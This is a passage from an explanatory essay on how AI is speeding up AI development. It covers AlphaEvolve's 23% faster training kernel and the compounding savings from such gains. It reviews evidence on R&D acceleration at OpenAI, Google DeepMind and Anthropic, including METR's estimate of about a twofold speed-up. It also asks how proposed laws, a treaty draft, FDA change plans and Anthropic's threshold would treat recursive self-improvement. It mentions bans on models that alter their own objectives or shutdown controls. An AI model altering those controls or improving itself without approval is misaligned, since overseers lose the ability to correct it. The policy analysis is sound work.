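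This violated a specification, since the approximate method was allowed to drop unlikely tokens but not the most likely one. Comparing that single step with an exact version would have been a much more sensitive test than checking whether Claude still answered questions well. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who noticed that Anthropic's published test for the compiler fault only printed the outputs instead of checking them. Even a test that checked the outputs might have missed a fault that came and went with the batch size, unless it ran under the same conditions as the real service.

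However, checking the serving program doesn't cover everything that shapes a model's answers. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) summarizes a later case in which three changes to the software around the model made the coding tool Claude Code worse for a month, though a proof about the kernels would have remained valid throughout. One of the changes added a single line to the model's standing instructions, which lowered its score on an evaluation by 3%.

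### What a faster kernel can lead to

Now suppose that every check works, and an AI makes training faster without changing what the training program computes. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up an important matrix multiplication kernel by 23%, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These two figures show how much of the training time the kernel took. If its share was f, the time saved is

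f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01,

so f = 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5%. Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore have saved only about 5%.

Savings can accumulate, though. If 69 successive improvements each cut training time by 1%, training takes about half as long, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5. Even if each improvement came with a perfect proof of equivalence, the company could then train the same model in half the time, or use the time saved to train a larger one.

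Anthropic makes a similar point about what it calls compute multipliers, in a passage that the programmer Willison quotes. With a multiplier of four, a company can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power, or use its full computing power to train a model that would otherwise have needed four times as much. Anthropic adds that the effects of multipliers combine, and that Claude may eventually discover multipliers by itself.

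Companies are unlikely to leave the saved computing power idle. In August 2026 OpenAI imposed security restrictions on experiments with its Astra models, and the computing power allocated to them fell by 59.2% in the following week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), work on other models offset about 85% of the reduction.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so a faster kernel helps Google train the models that will search for the next faster kernel. Chlipala's self-compiling compiler stops improving if its source code and output are fixed, because it reproduces itself exactly. Faster training doesn't stop in this way, because people use the time they save to train a different model. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, so each further improvement needs less human labour.

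### How much AI speeds up AI development

The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much work its agents do. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organization. OpenAI also said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But it warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these figures, because research has many other bottlenecks. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

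*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeeded in 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed in 75% of those that involved complex code for running trained models, which is the kind of code the restriction would leave to AI.

Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that at the end of November the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. "Recursive self-improvement"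 here means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. That help could be substantial without speeding up progress beyond its earlier trend, if the remaining problems are also getting harder. The October report is better evidence about the pace of progress because it was meant to assess it.

The largest estimate comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026)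 infers that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is 80% of a doubling if speed-ups multiply (2^0.8).

The published part of METR's case rests mainly on a benchmark index, on which Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) observes that, based only on released models, one could argue that the pace hasn't changed apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

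METR's tests of public models add some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. AI is therefore probably speeding up development at Anthropic, though by an uncertain amount, and it's less clear whether this is true at Google. The headline figures combine faster code with new training methods and better experiments, so we can't tell from them how much slower progress would be if AI could work only on the code.

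### Where rules put a pure speed improvement

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several limits on self-improving AI, but none draws the line between implementation and logic. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, says there are no agreed signals that self-improvement needs closer monitoring. Its research director Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell self-improvement apart from routine AI development. A faster training kernel is a good test case because it is an ordinary optimization that also helps to build the next model.

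| Rule | Status | What it restricts | A faster kernel with the same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned, not yet introduced on September 29, 2026 | Models that improve themselves recursively, or change their own objectives or controls | Allowed by the limit on objectives and controls; unclear under the ban on self-improvement |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A proposal from a research institute | Large training runs and research that advances frontier AI | Doesn't change the size of a run; may count as restricted research |
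| FDA change plans | In force | Changes to a medical device outside an approved plan | Usually allowed if the device's results and safety stay the same |

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced the plan for the Human Control Over AI Act in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that independently alter their basic objectives or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Both bans would last until the government had set up safeguards and a new agency had approved the activity. An AI that only makes a kernel faster changes none of those objectives or controls. But AlphaEvolve's kernel helped train the models that AlphaEvolve uses, so a broad definition of recursive self-improvement could include that kernel work. A narrow definition might exclude it because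 engineers chose the task and decided whether to use the result.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a simpler rule, proposed by an international group of scientists, that no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval. This rule would let engineers approve faster kernels, with no limit on how many.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would limit the amount of arithmetic in a training run. It would ban new runs of more than about 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A kernel that does the same operations twice as fast doesn't change the count, so the run finishes sooner but can't get any bigger. A better training method could undermine the limit. With a compute multiplier of four, a run of 10^24 operations produces a model that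 would previously have needed 4 × 10^24. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on training algorithms and software, and inspectors would check that monitored runs use only approved methods.

Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible, so a faster kernel might fall outside them. But it would still weaken the treaty's limit on computing power outside monitored facilities, which is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. If software became twice as fast, those 16 chips could do the work of 32. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

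The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a system for approving changes to AI in advance. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a company to submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies to sell a medical device. The plan lists the changes the company intends to make, the methods and tests it will use for each, and the risks and benefits. For example, a company might plan to retrain a program that looks for tumours in scans, and to release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can release versions that meet the plan's conditions without applying again.

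Companies don't need such a plan for every change. The FDA's general rules require a new application when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A faster program that gives identical results usually wouldn't need one. A quantized version might miss a tumour that the original found, so the company would have to assess that risk or include the change in its plan. The FDA can set limits like these because a medical device has an approved purpose and measurable results, both of which a general-purpose language model lacks for most of its uses.

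Anthropic's safety policy is based on the pace of progress rather than the kind of change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that one of its thresholds applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A hundred harmless-looking kernels would therefore count if together they sped up progress enough. It is hard to tell when the company has reached the threshold. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks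 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
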